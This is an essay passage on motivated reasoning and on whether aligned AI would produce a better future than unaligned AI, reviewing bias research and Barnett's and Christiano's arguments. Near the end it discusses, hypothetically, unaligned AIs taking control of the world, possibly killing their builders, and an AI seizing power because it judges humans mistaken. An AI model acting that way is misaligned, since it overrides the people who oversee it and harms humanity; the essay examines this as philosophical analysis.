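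Asking people for their prior beliefs before showing them any evidence can separate a wish from a prior, but only if the wish is new. Suppose someone started at 0.5 and has already read three things on the subject, all worthless as evidence, and her wish added 0.7 to her log-odds each time. She is now at 0.89, and if a psychologist asks for her prior belief, she will truthfully say 0.89. The effect of her past wishes is now part of her prior, and correct use of Bayes' rule will preserve it. This is a serious problem for the researcher, who has been reading about AI and the future for years.

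A wish may bias how someone assesses the evidence rather than enter the update as a separate term. On Kunda's account, it affects which memories and arguments come to mind, and so how strong the evidence looks. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports a suggestion that wishes may have no influence on the final step of updating, only on how people select and interpret information beforehand. If so, the bias is inside the likelihood ratio and looks like an ordinary opinion about how good an argument is.

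### An experiment in which the evidence is worthless

Thaler's experiment avoids much of this by giving people messages from which an unbiased reader would learn nothing. In June 2018 he asked about a thousand Americans online factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told them that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants gave their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

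Participants then received a message that the answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. They had to say how likely it was to be from True News, and better answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

Someone who has honestly reported her median guess thinks the true answer is equally likely to be greater or less than that guess. Neither a "greater" message nor a "less" message gives her evidence about its source, so she should trust them equally, whatever her politics. A Republican who already believes that murder rose sharply under Obama will have given a high guess, so his prior belief is no reason to trust "greater" over "less". If he does trust "greater" more, the most likely reason is that he wants it to be true.

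Participants rated messages that suited their party about 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among strong partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, ratings fell between the two. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results. If wishes shift beliefs equally in both directions, a 9-point gap corresponds to a wish of roughly 0.2 in log-odds, which would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.55. That is well below the 0.7 in the invented example, although it's an average over people who cared about these topics to very different degrees.

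Another of Thaler's results suggests that past wishes do accumulate in people's priors. Fake News always pushes people further in the direction of their existing mistake, so someone whose guess is too high is told that the answer is higher still. On political topics, participants trusted Fake News about 6 points more than True News, while on neutral topics they didn't favor it. This is hard to explain if political mistakes come only from bad luck or bad information, but it makes sense if the wish that produced the mistake is still there.

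The design assumes that people's first guesses are their real medians. Thaler checked several ways this could fail. For example, the result was much the same among people whose guess was exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds. He also considered whether participants might guess hastily, then think again after seeing the message and only then arrive at the more partisan belief they had honestly held all along. They spent about as long on welcome messages as on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), so they don't seem to think harder about good news. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't quite exclude it, since equal extra thought could still bring partisans back to their real priors.

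### Political reasoning and the trouble with swapping results

Most studies of political bias are more vulnerable to this kind of objection. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticises the two most common designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods to everybody but vary whether the conclusion is politically welcome. In the other, they present the same information as backed by one party or the other. Random assignment normally settles questions of cause and effect, but in both designs it changes more than what people want to believe. A welcome conclusion is usually one they already thought likely, and the reader who put the same study at 64% or 17% shows how much difference prior belief can make without any wish. Similarly, someone who has generally found one party reliable has a reason to give weight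 to its endorsement.

Cusimano and Lombrozo's tipping experiment is less exposed to this objection, because there people's wishes and prior guesses mostly pointed in opposite directions.

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study in this literature, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret a small table of results. In one version, 223 patients who used a new skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while among patients who didn't use it, 107 got better and 21 got worse. About 75% of the treated patients improved, compared with 84% of the untreated ones, so the cream seems to have done harm, but most people notice the 223 and conclude that it works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as data on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns made crime go up or down. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong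 answer.

People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, whatever their politics. On the handgun ban problem, being good with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics. In Kahan and colleagues' statistical model, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it was welcome than when it wasn't, compared with a gap of 25 points for less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their ability selectively, working through the arithmetic when the easy answer threatens their side and otherwise accepting that answer.

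This finding became influential partly because it implies that cleverer people are more biased about politics. But a liberal who thinks gun bans reduce crime has both a wish and a prior belief. If the table seems to show the opposite, she may check her arithmetic because the answer surprised her, as she might recheck a restaurant bill that came to four times what she expected. This would still be a mistake, because the question was what the table showed and not what was true about guns, but it would be confirmation bias rather than motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) that studies of this kind often confound group identity with prior factual beliefs.

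In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) repeated the gun and skin-cream problems with 1,000 people, first asking them how they thought gun control affected crime. The numeracy effect appeared when people were sorted by this prior belief, but not when they were sorted by political identity. This is roughly what one would expect if the effect came from prior belief, although some of those beliefs may have come from wishes. Showing the numbers as marks on a line also made people far more accurate, whether or not the result suited them, so much of the difficulty seems to have been unrelated to politics.

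Other attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed, though researchers disagree about how to count them. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning in general but not the extra bias among numerate people. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, studied 746 Western Europeans and reported reproducing the effect, but also reported that highly numerate people were no more polarized than others. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no sign that politics affected their answers.

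Members of the original team had replied that some failures might be due to small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore used a nationally representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after confirming with one of the original researchers that it was suitable. They tested gun control and four other divisive topics. More numerate people were more accurate, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, less numerate people if anything showed more political bias.

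However, people in the same study were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their political identity. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for prior beliefs, the figure fell only to 8.1 points, and a match with prior belief separately added about 6 points. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that a wish, or something like it, has an effect of its own, because a survey question measures a belief only roughly, and the part it misses may show up in the results as an effect of identity.

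So the evidence that better reasoners are more politically biased is weak. The evidence for a modest bias toward one's own side is stronger, but even that bias may not be universal. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier work as a whole doesn't justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

### What psychologists still can't settle

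Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated reasoning is real and that researchers have replicated the basic effect many times. They think wishes and prior beliefs probably both contribute to most of the observed biases, but that it is still hard to tell how much each contributes in a given case. They discuss a promising study by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of a fictitious study, some without knowing its results. Both their beliefs and their wishes affected their ratings.

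Even with separate measurements, people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works. The second possibility matters a good deal for the convergence claim, because the researcher may want humans to keep control of the galaxy partly because she thinks an AI civilization would be empty of anything worthwhile. That wish follows from her belief, so it can't be the original cause of it. But she would want her two children to grow old whatever she thought about AI civilizations, so a charge of bias is more plausible if it is based on that wish.

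People also disagree about what an unbiased person would do. On one view, someone who has formed her outlook carefully may expect flaws in arguments against it and look harder for them. The researcher could say that she has examined a dozen arguments for handing the future to AI, found a flaw in each, and reasonably suspects that the thirteenth has one too. On the opposing view, she should judge the thirteenth argument on its merits, whether or not she likes its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the first view depends on how people acquired their outlook. If she found flaws in those dozen arguments because she was looking for them, and never looked as hard at the arguments on her own side, her record doesn't justify her suspicion of the thirteenth. They regard the choice of standard as a normative question that experiments can't answer.

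### How much a convenient conclusion proves

The same arithmetic applies to an accusation of bias. Suppose a critic thinks a researcher is equally likely to be biased or unbiased, and then learns that she accepts the convergence claim. If 95% of biased people in her position would accept it, and 70% of unbiased people would too, the critic should raise his estimate that she is biased from 50% to only about 58%. If just 10% of unbiased people would accept it, he should raise it to about 90%.

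How suspicious her conclusion looks therefore depends on how often an honest person would reach it, which depends on how good the argument is. A critic who thinks the argument is terrible will see strong evidence of bias, while a defender who thinks it is sound will see hardly any. Both may be calculating correctly, but they learn nothing about the argument, because their judgments of bias rest on opinions of it they already held. For the same reason, the match between Barnett's hope of living longer and his view of unaligned AI is also weak evidence against him.

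Changing the wish while keeping the evidence and prior beliefs the same would give better evidence. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing* that scholars now mostly agree that experiments need to manipulate people's desires, but argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly in research on politics. Comparing alignment researchers who have children with those who don't wouldn't be enough, since the two groups may also differ in age, what they have read, and much else that affects their beliefs.

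Thaler's method needs a question with a numerical answer that the experimenter can look up, so it can't test beliefs about the impartial value of a galaxy. A version of the lawsuit experiment might come closer. Experimenters could give everyone the same file on two imaginary futures, one run by humans and one by machines, and randomly assign each person to argue for one of them. Each person would then predict, for money, how a neutral panel had scored the two futures. If the predictions differed by assigned side, that would show that wishes can affect judgments of this kind, though not that they had affected any particular researcher's.

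An experimenter can't remove a researcher's personal stake in human values by changing her species or whether she has children. The closest substitute is to keep the argument the same and change who benefits from it. Even this test can mislead if changing the beneficiary changes her prior beliefs as well as her wishes.

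## Whether expertise protects against bias, and what alignment researchers stand to gain

Most of the people in the experiments on self-interest and politics were students or online volunteers, who spent a few minutes on each question. Alignment researchers have often thought about their questions for years, and many know the literature on bias well. Studies of other experts are mostly discouraging about whether such experience and knowledge protect against bias, though critics have cast serious doubt on one of the most striking studies.

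### Philosophers and irrelevant details

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. In one puzzle, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Someone can save them by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person or, in another version, by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. When participants saw the switch first, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad. When they saw the push first, 45% did. The order of the questions has no bearing on whether either act is wrong, but it influenced philosophers about as much as the other academics.

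Professors who specialised in ethics did no better than the other philosophers. The share of ethicists who rated their two boxcar cases the same rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the others. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that ethicists are worse.

Another puzzle offered a choice between saving some people for certain and gambling on saving everyone. 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, but 32% did when the same options described how many would be saved. The researchers also told half the participants to reflect carefully, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took much longer, but the wording and the order swayed them just as much.

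The evidence about general principles is weaker. An earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), found that the order of the puzzles also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In that study, 62% of philosophers supported the doctrine after one order and 46% after the other. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance. This weakness matters here because the convergence claim is more like a general principle than a verdict on a single case.

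These cases show that years of training don't stop irrelevant things from affecting moral judgment. They aren't cases of motivated reasoning, because nobody wants the boxcar questions to come in a particular order. A wish to reach a particular conclusion might be easier or harder to resist than the effects of order or wording.

### Rationalization by people who are good at arguing

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that philosophers are probably no better than other people at keeping their wishes out of their reasoning. Rationalization, in their sense, is motivated reasoning by someone who favours a conclusion and then looks for arguments to justify it. In a later blog post, Ellis and Schwitzgebel (2018) say that rationalization, like crime, requires a motive and an opportunity, and that ethics provides plenty of both. People care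 about the answers and can't look them up. They also have to decide which objections are serious, which authorities to trust and when to stop looking, and their wishes can influence each decision. Training may even make excuses easier to find, since an ethicist who wants to steal a library book can probably use any of several moral theories to justify it.

Their evidence that cleverness makes bias worse is weaker now, because part of it was Kahan's work on numeracy and politics, which later researchers mostly failed to replicate. They also cite a study by Schwitzgebel and Rust that compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. If ethicists were unusually good at inventing principles to excuse their habits, their stated opinions should have matched their behaviour more closely than the other groups' did. The match was similar, and fairly loose, in all three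 groups. This suggests that ethicists rationalize about as much as their colleagues, though the measure is indirect.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis also discuss cases that point the other way. Some philosophers accepted Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries should give most of their wealth to charity, though presumably few wanted it to be true. Many people in effective altruism have given away a good part of their income for similar reasons. Both groups can evidently accept some conclusions they would rather avoid. But it is harder to accept that the universe might do just as well without one's children than to accept an argument that costs money.

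### Experts who work for one side

Courts often ask psychologists to judge how dangerous an offender is. Experts for the prosecution tend to give higher risk scores than experts for the defence, but that could be because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and misled them about which side had hired them. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The difference varied in size, up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

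These experts were doing their ordinary work with standard scoring methods, and their professional codes required them to be objective. The researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still tended to think that people unlike themselves were most at risk of this bias.

An alignment researcher paid by a safety organisation is in a somewhat similar position. But the forensic experts quickly formed an allegiance to strangers, whereas she probably joined her side because she already agreed with it. Prior agreement is an innocent explanation that Murrie and colleagues' deception ruled out for the experts, but it's hard to rule out in her case.

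A consultant has described estimating the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for a startup that never pressed for a particular result but paid well and provided good dinners and trips. Rereading the published analysis about a decade later, the consultant found that nearly every choice of method and every estimate had leaned slightly in the device's favour. Peer reviewers had missed the bias because each choice was reasonable on its own, and the consultant had felt objective throughout.

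Small biases matter more when people multiply estimates together. If ten numbers are each 10% too high, their product is about 2.6 times what it should be (1.1¹⁰). If each number were as likely to be too low as too high, the errors would mostly cancel out. Someone estimating the value of a galaxy run by humans has to guess how likely humans are to survive, how much of the galaxy they will settle, what they will use it for, how many of the minds in it will be happy, and much else. A small bias in the same direction in each guess could make her total badly wrong.

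### A disputed study of researchers' politics

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, seem to have found the same thing in science. They reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates.

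Average estimates differed little by politics: +0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it. When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines, experience and other characteristics, the gap grew to 0.085 and became statistically significant. They attributed about two thirds of it to five decisions the teams made in setting up their analyses.

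Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these figures but found that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau classified disciplines. Their coding effectively left out 80 estimates from four teams, which happened to contradict the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl corrected this, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, which were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants.

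In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism and point out that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample. But the result disappears when four teams return to the analysis, so it is not good evidence that researchers' politics shape their findings. Its disappearance isn't good evidence against that either, because few of the teams opposed immigration.

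May (2021), in *Bias in Science*, argues that political ideology influences scientists less than money and the desire for recognition and promotion do, and that these motives are as common among chemists as among sociologists. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 91% admitted to at least one questionable practice, such as reporting only the studies that had "worked".

May also describes a comparison of trials of heart treatments, funded mainly by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the trials published before 2000, 57% reported that the treatment had an effect, compared with 8% of those published after 2000, when researchers had to register their plans in advance. Other things may have changed too, but scientists presumably didn't become much more expert around 2000. The registration rule, which limited researchers' choices, seems to have reduced bias that their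 expertise had not prevented.

### What defenders of the convergence claim stand to gain

A motive can explain a belief only if it favours that belief, and it isn't always obvious which belief a motive favours. A commenter on the blog post about Borjas and Breznau points out that some libertarians like immigration partly because it might weaken support for social programmes. It's therefore unclear whether a researcher who favours immigration should want to find that it weakens this support. Several motives in the AI debate are equally ambiguous.

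People who think of themselves as impartial and want to survive have a motive to believe the convergence claim, because if it is true, they don't have to choose between their lives and their principles. Wanting to protect their children gives them a similar motive, as it does for the imaginary researcher.

For some people, though, the wish to survive favours the other side. Suppose advanced AI would cure most diseases as soon as it arrived, and delaying it by ten years would cut the risk of it killing everyone from 20% to 10%. For a 25-year-old with a 1% chance of dying during those ten years, the delay lowers the total risk of death from 20% to about 11%. For an 80-year-old with a 60% chance of dying in that time, it raises the total risk from 20% to 64%.

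Careers and research funding give alignment researchers an interest in the problem being serious, difficult and solvable. If unaligned AI would be harmless, or if alignment were either easy or hopeless, there would be less reason to pay them. They therefore have a motive to believe the comparative version of the convergence claim, that unaligned AI would be much worse than aligned AI, but little motive to believe the stronger claim that human values are the best possible target. Most of their jobs don't depend even on the comparative version, since the danger to eight billion people is reason enough to employ them. It matters more to researchers whose funders care mainly about the very distant future, because they have to explain why human survival makes that future better.

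Dung notes in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that many people entered the field because of their ethical beliefs, such as concern about extinction. Their salaries can't have caused beliefs they already held, but may make those beliefs harder to abandon. Schwitzgebel and Ellis quote Tolstoy, who thought that even very clever people can seldom see a simple truth if it would refute conclusions "on which they have built their lives". An alignment researcher who changed her mind might have to explain herself to colleagues, funders and the students she had persuaded to join her.

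Owning company shares creates more mixed incentives. Some alignment researchers work for companies that build advanced AI, and those who own shares profit when their company does well. Customers want AI that does what they ask, so shareholders have a financial motive to believe that aligned AI is good and that their company can make it. But they would lose money if governments halted development for twenty years, and the prospect of losing a galaxy full of good lives is an argument for such a halt. The most convenient belief for a shareholder is therefore that aligned AI will be wonderful and that the risk of unaligned AI is too small to justify a long delay.

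People who want standing in a community usually have a motive to agree with it, whatever it believes. It would be awkward to tell friends who are all trying to prevent an AI takeover that one might be fine, or to tell friends who look forward to machines replacing humanity that it would be bad. But some people gain attention by disagreeing with their friends, so the desire for standing doesn't always favour agreement.

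Being human presumably biases people toward the convergence claim, but the critics are human too, so this bias can't by itself explain why one side accepts the claim and the other rejects it. It could still make both sides rate a human future too highly, with the critics less affected.

### What the critics stand to gain

Barnett's hope that AI will speed up medicine in time to help him gives him only an indirect motive to believe that a civilization run by unaligned AI would be valuable. A person could want quick cures and still think such a civilization would be worthless, but he would then have to weigh his own life against the future of the galaxy. He doesn't face that choice if he believes the AI civilization would be valuable.

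People who own or work for AI companies also have a commercial interest in believing that delays aren't worthwhile. A founder who expects a pause to bankrupt her company may be relieved to hear that even an AI that escaped human control might create something valuable. The alignment researcher with shares has much the same interest, so we can't tell which side someone will take just from knowing that she has money in AI. Neither the founder nor the researcher has a commercial reason to prefer unaligned AI to aligned AI.

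Some critics may be proud of having a wide moral circle, of caring about many kinds of beings, including animals and perhaps machines. That pride makes it satisfying to catch other people favouring their own species, and it inclines these critics to conclude that the convergence claim is a prejudice. But many defenders are proud of the same thing. The convergence claim lets them think they care about every kind of mind without having to give up anything important for minds that aren't human. Bocian and Miazek's finding that people with a stronger "moral self" showed more self-interest bias could apply to either group.

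Critics also have careers and reputations. Someone known for accusing alignment researchers of bias would be embarrassed to discover that the researchers had been right for good reasons. Someone who studies the welfare of AI systems has a professional interest in those systems having welfare. This is a motive to take artificial minds seriously, but it doesn't clearly favour either side, because a future run by humans with aligned AI might also contain a great many artificial minds.

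### What people have written about bias in alignment research

Dung argues that values influence alignment research more than they influence most sciences, and that researchers often fail to make this clear. For example, developers commonly train a chatbot by asking people to compare its answers and rewarding it for the kinds they prefer. The developers may then report that the chatbot has become more "helpful". But this conclusion depends on a judgment about what helpfulness is, because people may prefer an easy answer to a better one that takes more effort to read.

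Dung also worries that the companies leading alignment research are the ones making AI more powerful. He fears "alignment washing", in which a company does safety research that improves its image and avoids research that might hurt its profits. He recommends more public funding, and more scrutiny of researchers' values by the public and by other disciplines. He gives good reasons to expect bias but doesn't measure it, and his subject is experiments on AI systems rather than arguments about impartial value. His point about language still applies to those arguments, though. "Aligned" sounds like praise, and someone who hears it often may start to assume that an aligned AI is morally good, a mistake that favours the convergence claim.

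Another alignment researcher, who previously worked on a US government programme about bias in intelligence analysis, argues that the field underestimates motivated reasoning. On this view, modest biases affect what people read, how they judge it, what they remember, how they frame the question and which experts they trust, and these effects multiply. The field also has little to correct these biases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions when their subject follows stable patterns and they get plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet these conditions, but nobody has practised predicting what happens after machines become more capable than humans.

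This researcher sees possible motives for bias on both sides. Some people may want to look forward to a bright future, while others may be proud of their willingness to face doom. To illustrate framing, the researcher compares two estimates of AI risk. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for AI to cause a disaster and put the probability at about 5%, later raising it to 10%. Nate Soares listed things that would all have to go right to avoid a disaster and put the probability of one above 90%.

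The choice of list can greatly change the estimate. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all six is about 5%. If they are steps toward disaster, disaster is unlikely, but if they are requirements for safety, the chance of disaster is about 95%. A person could choose either list without wanting a particular answer, and could then defend every number on it.

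This work is mostly about how likely a catastrophe is. Barnett and JKM write more directly about bias in judgments of what a human future is worth, but they infer that bias from people's arguments and priorities rather than testing for it.

A little evidence comes from effective altruism, which overlaps with the alignment field. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation in the movement, once published an evaluation of how much it had influenced people's plans. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, later questioned in more detail some of the people it had counted as its biggest successes, and some of them described a significantly smaller influence than it had claimed. This may be a sign of wishful thinking, but the biggest successes on any list are likely to include some chance overestimates, so we would expect a second look to produce lower estimates even if the first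 had been unbiased.

The people who publish arguments are also not a random sample. Suppose a hundred people honestly estimate how much the value of the future depends on alignment, some too high and some too low, and the ten with the highest estimates enter the field. Those ten will probably write most of the articles. A reader who averages the estimates in those articles will get too high a figure, even though nobody engaged in motivated reasoning. The same can happen among critics, since people with mild doubts seldom write essays about them.

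No experiment appears to directly test whether alignment researchers' interests bias their views about the value of a human future. Murrie and colleagues' method would be hard to copy, because someone who has spent ten years trying to keep AI under human control already has a side, and an experimenter couldn't persuade her that she was working for the other one.

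## The argument that aligned AI leads to a better future, premise by premise

A critic who finds it suspicious that someone accepts the convergence claim must have a view about how good the argument for it is. Defenders seldom write the argument out in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Unaligned AIs would probably have no conscious experience, or would pursue aims of little or no impartial value.
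2. Some humans hold impartial values.
3. If humans have aligned AI, some of the world's resources will go towards what those people value.
4. As long as humans stay in charge, they can change course later, and could even hand the future to AIs if that turned out to be best.

If these premises are true, aligned AI is better in expectation than unaligned AI, and keeping humans in control has some extra value as insurance. They don't imply that human values are the best possible target.

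Barnett, whose essays of 2024 and 2025 contain the most detailed objections, accepts that some humans are utilitarians but disputes most of the other premises. He thinks that by total utilitarian standards the value of alignment is unclear and could well be about zero, though he doesn't conclude that unaligned AI would be better. He still supports useful alignment work because it would be good for people alive now.

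### Whether unaligned AIs would feel anything

Hedonistic utilitarians think that only experiences matter, so for them a galaxy of machines that feel nothing has no value in itself. Humans are conscious, and nobody knows whether an advanced AI would be. A commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay suggested that many people in the field also think of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and of joy, curiosity and friendship as among the things humans use that ability to get. On this view, a machine could be intelligent without feeling joy.

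Barnett thinks consciousness is probably not so rare. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, complex minds may tend to have it. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process it the same way. Barnett also doesn't see why an odd goal would stop an AI from enjoying its work. People get real satisfaction from owning a luxury watch, and an AI might get it from making a paperclip. Preference utilitarians care about satisfied desires rather than pleasant experiences, so they may count an AI's desires even if it feels nothing.

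The octopus is only modest evidence about machines, because octopuses and humans both evolved as animals with bodies to feed and protect. Barnett expects AIs that learn to act in the physical world to face similar pressures, but an AI that mostly writes software might not.

Barnett has a better argument, which works even if machine consciousness is rare. Most of the minds in a human-run galaxy would probably also be machines. He expects humans to build whichever AIs do the work most cheaply, conscious or not, and unaligned AIs would face much the same costs. Machines would then be about as likely to be conscious in one future as in the other. The eight billion people now alive are certainly conscious, but they hardly affect a total that includes trillions of machines. So doubts about machine consciousness favour aligned AI mainly if humans would deliberately make the minds they created conscious.

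Research on current systems can't settle whether they feel anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews the evidence that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have something that works like pleasure and pain. In one study it describes, Ren and colleagues generated transcripts of many kinds of conversation, from creative collaborations to dull clerical tasks, and inferred from models' choices how much the models valued each one. They also trained simple predictors to estimate these values from the internal states of twelve models. A method like this could show that a model consistently treats some conversations as better than others, but not that it feels the difference, because an unconscious system might make the same choices.

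Consciousness could also make a future worse. An AI that didn't care about suffering might create vast numbers of worker programs that felt pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Barnett has raised the same possibility for humans with aligned AI, who might tolerate machines' suffering for the same reasons they tolerate factory farms.

### Whether their aims would be worth anything

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned against confusing an AI whose own life is valuable with an AI that wants valuable things. An AI could enjoy every moment of its existence and still want nothing except to cover planets with car parks. Christiano thought that what an AI wants matters far more over the long run than what it feels, because its wants determine what happens to all the other stars.

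Christiano was answering people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought they were comparing AI to children, and that comparing it to corporations would be just as accurate. We can imagine automated children spreading through the universe and making strange art, but we can just as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same and maximizing something like profit. He didn't think either comparison was at all accurate, and his point was that we can't learn what an AI would do with a galaxy from a comforting analogy.

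He also pointed out that companies will be able to design AIs to win sympathy. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted that it deserved the galaxy would look cruel. This would bias people towards the critics' side, and could affect even people with no personal stake in the answer.

Yet Christiano rejected a view common among his colleagues, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor to humanity. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a future run by such an AI must be worth at least 90% as much as one with aligned AI. His example, which he admitted was impractical, was a civilization that had evolved inside a simulation, much as humans evolved on Earth. He guessed that what unaligned AIs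 did for themselves might be valuable enough to make up for about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment. He thought further reflection could move this figure to zero or above 90%. When the range is that wide even for someone who has thought hard about the question, wishful thinking could easily influence which figure he settles on.

Barnett's main answer to the paperclip and PepsiCo examples is that nobody will pick an AI's aims at random. Developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of human ideas about what is worth having. He therefore expects even unaligned AIs to have values fairly similar to human ones. He grants that an AI could learn human concepts without adopting human preferences.

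Fairly similar values may not be good enough, however. According to the fragility of value thesis, strongly optimizing for slightly wrong values produces a future of almost no worth. One of Barnett's critics in the comments thought that even if two civilizations both tried to create good experiences, one could easily produce a hundred times less value by the other's standards with the same computing power. But this would also weaken the case for human control, because human altruists disagree about which experiences are best. If slightly wrong values lead to almost worthless results, then most of what human altruists build will be almost worthless too, unless they come to agree on reflection.

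Another reply is that the unaligned AIs that matter here are the ones that take control of the world. Such an AI has acted against the wishes of the people who built it, perhaps killing them, and this is evidence about its values that should change what we infer from its training data. Barnett's argument from training data is about AIs in general, and the ones that seize power may be worse than the rest. However, an AI with strong moral convictions could also seize power if it thought humans were making terrible mistakes.

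### How much humans would spend on impartial good

Few people deny that some humans hold impartial values, but it is less clear how much of the galaxy would be used as those humans want. In an earlier essay, Barnett noted that a typical American household in 2019 spent only 3.1% of its money on gifts and charity, and most of the rest on things like housing and cars. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, but he doesn't think this has made them highly altruistic, and he doesn't expect wealth from aligned AI to do so either.

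He also points out that human values often conflict with total utilitarianism. People bring other conscious beings into existence mostly for food. Most people want to keep wild places wild, even though animals may suffer there, and even if a data centre on the same land could run an enormous number of happy minds. Governments that worry about falling birth rates don't force their citizens to have children, however happy those children would be. An unaligned AI that didn't care about preserving forests might therefore do better by utilitarian standards.

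The critic who thought that near misses could be worth a hundred times less disagreed with Barnett about where the future's value would come from. This critic, who works in the field and acknowledged a possible bias, argued that someone trying to create as much well-being as possible could get far more of it from a given amount of computing power than would arise by accident while computers did other work. If so, nearly all the future's impartial value would come from people trying to produce it, even if they controlled only a small share of the resources.

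That share might also grow through trade. Suppose 10% of people want vast amounts of computing power in order to do good, while the other 90% compete for status. If the status-seekers mostly want land on Earth or the prettiest stars, they may sell their computing power cheaply. The same critic thought that the very rich already devote a large part of their wealth to what they call altruism, which matters because a few very rich people may have more say over the future than millions of typical households. But what they call altruism may include paying for an opera house, which would do little to fill the galaxy with good lives.

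Barnett answered that an AI which makes itself happy for selfish reasons creates as much value as an altruist who makes someone else equally happy. He's right about each happy life, but there might be far fewer of them, since a selfish being has little reason to create more beings. Barnett thinks there could be more happy lives with unaligned AI, because aligned AI might make a small human population very rich, while unaligned AIs could be much more numerous and each consume less. His critic thought that both futures would contain very little value compared with what deliberate altruists could achieve.

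Even if the critic is right about this, unaligned AIs might include altruists of their own. Another commenter used a simple model to explain why a person should still prefer to keep human values. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, and humans hold a thousand of them in equal measure, including the imaginary researcher's. Her values then get one thousandth of the weight in a human-run future, but only one millionth in expectation if an AI's values are drawn at random from the million.

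Barnett objected that similar reasoning should make people dread the next generation of humans, whose values nobody knows either. Utilitarianism wasn't part of anyone's culture 500 years ago, so it might not last among humans. The commenter replied that future humans will share much more of our background than AIs will. Humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which probably helps explain why some become utilitarians, and an AI may have none of these. Barnett thinks AIs probably will feel pleasure and pain, and could even be more utilitarian than humans.

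The thousandfold advantage in the commenter's model comes entirely from assuming a fresh random draw, which poorly describes a system that learns from human writing. But a weaker version of the point still holds. If a rare value depends on several facts about human beings, and AIs share only some of them, fewer AIs than humans will probably hold it.

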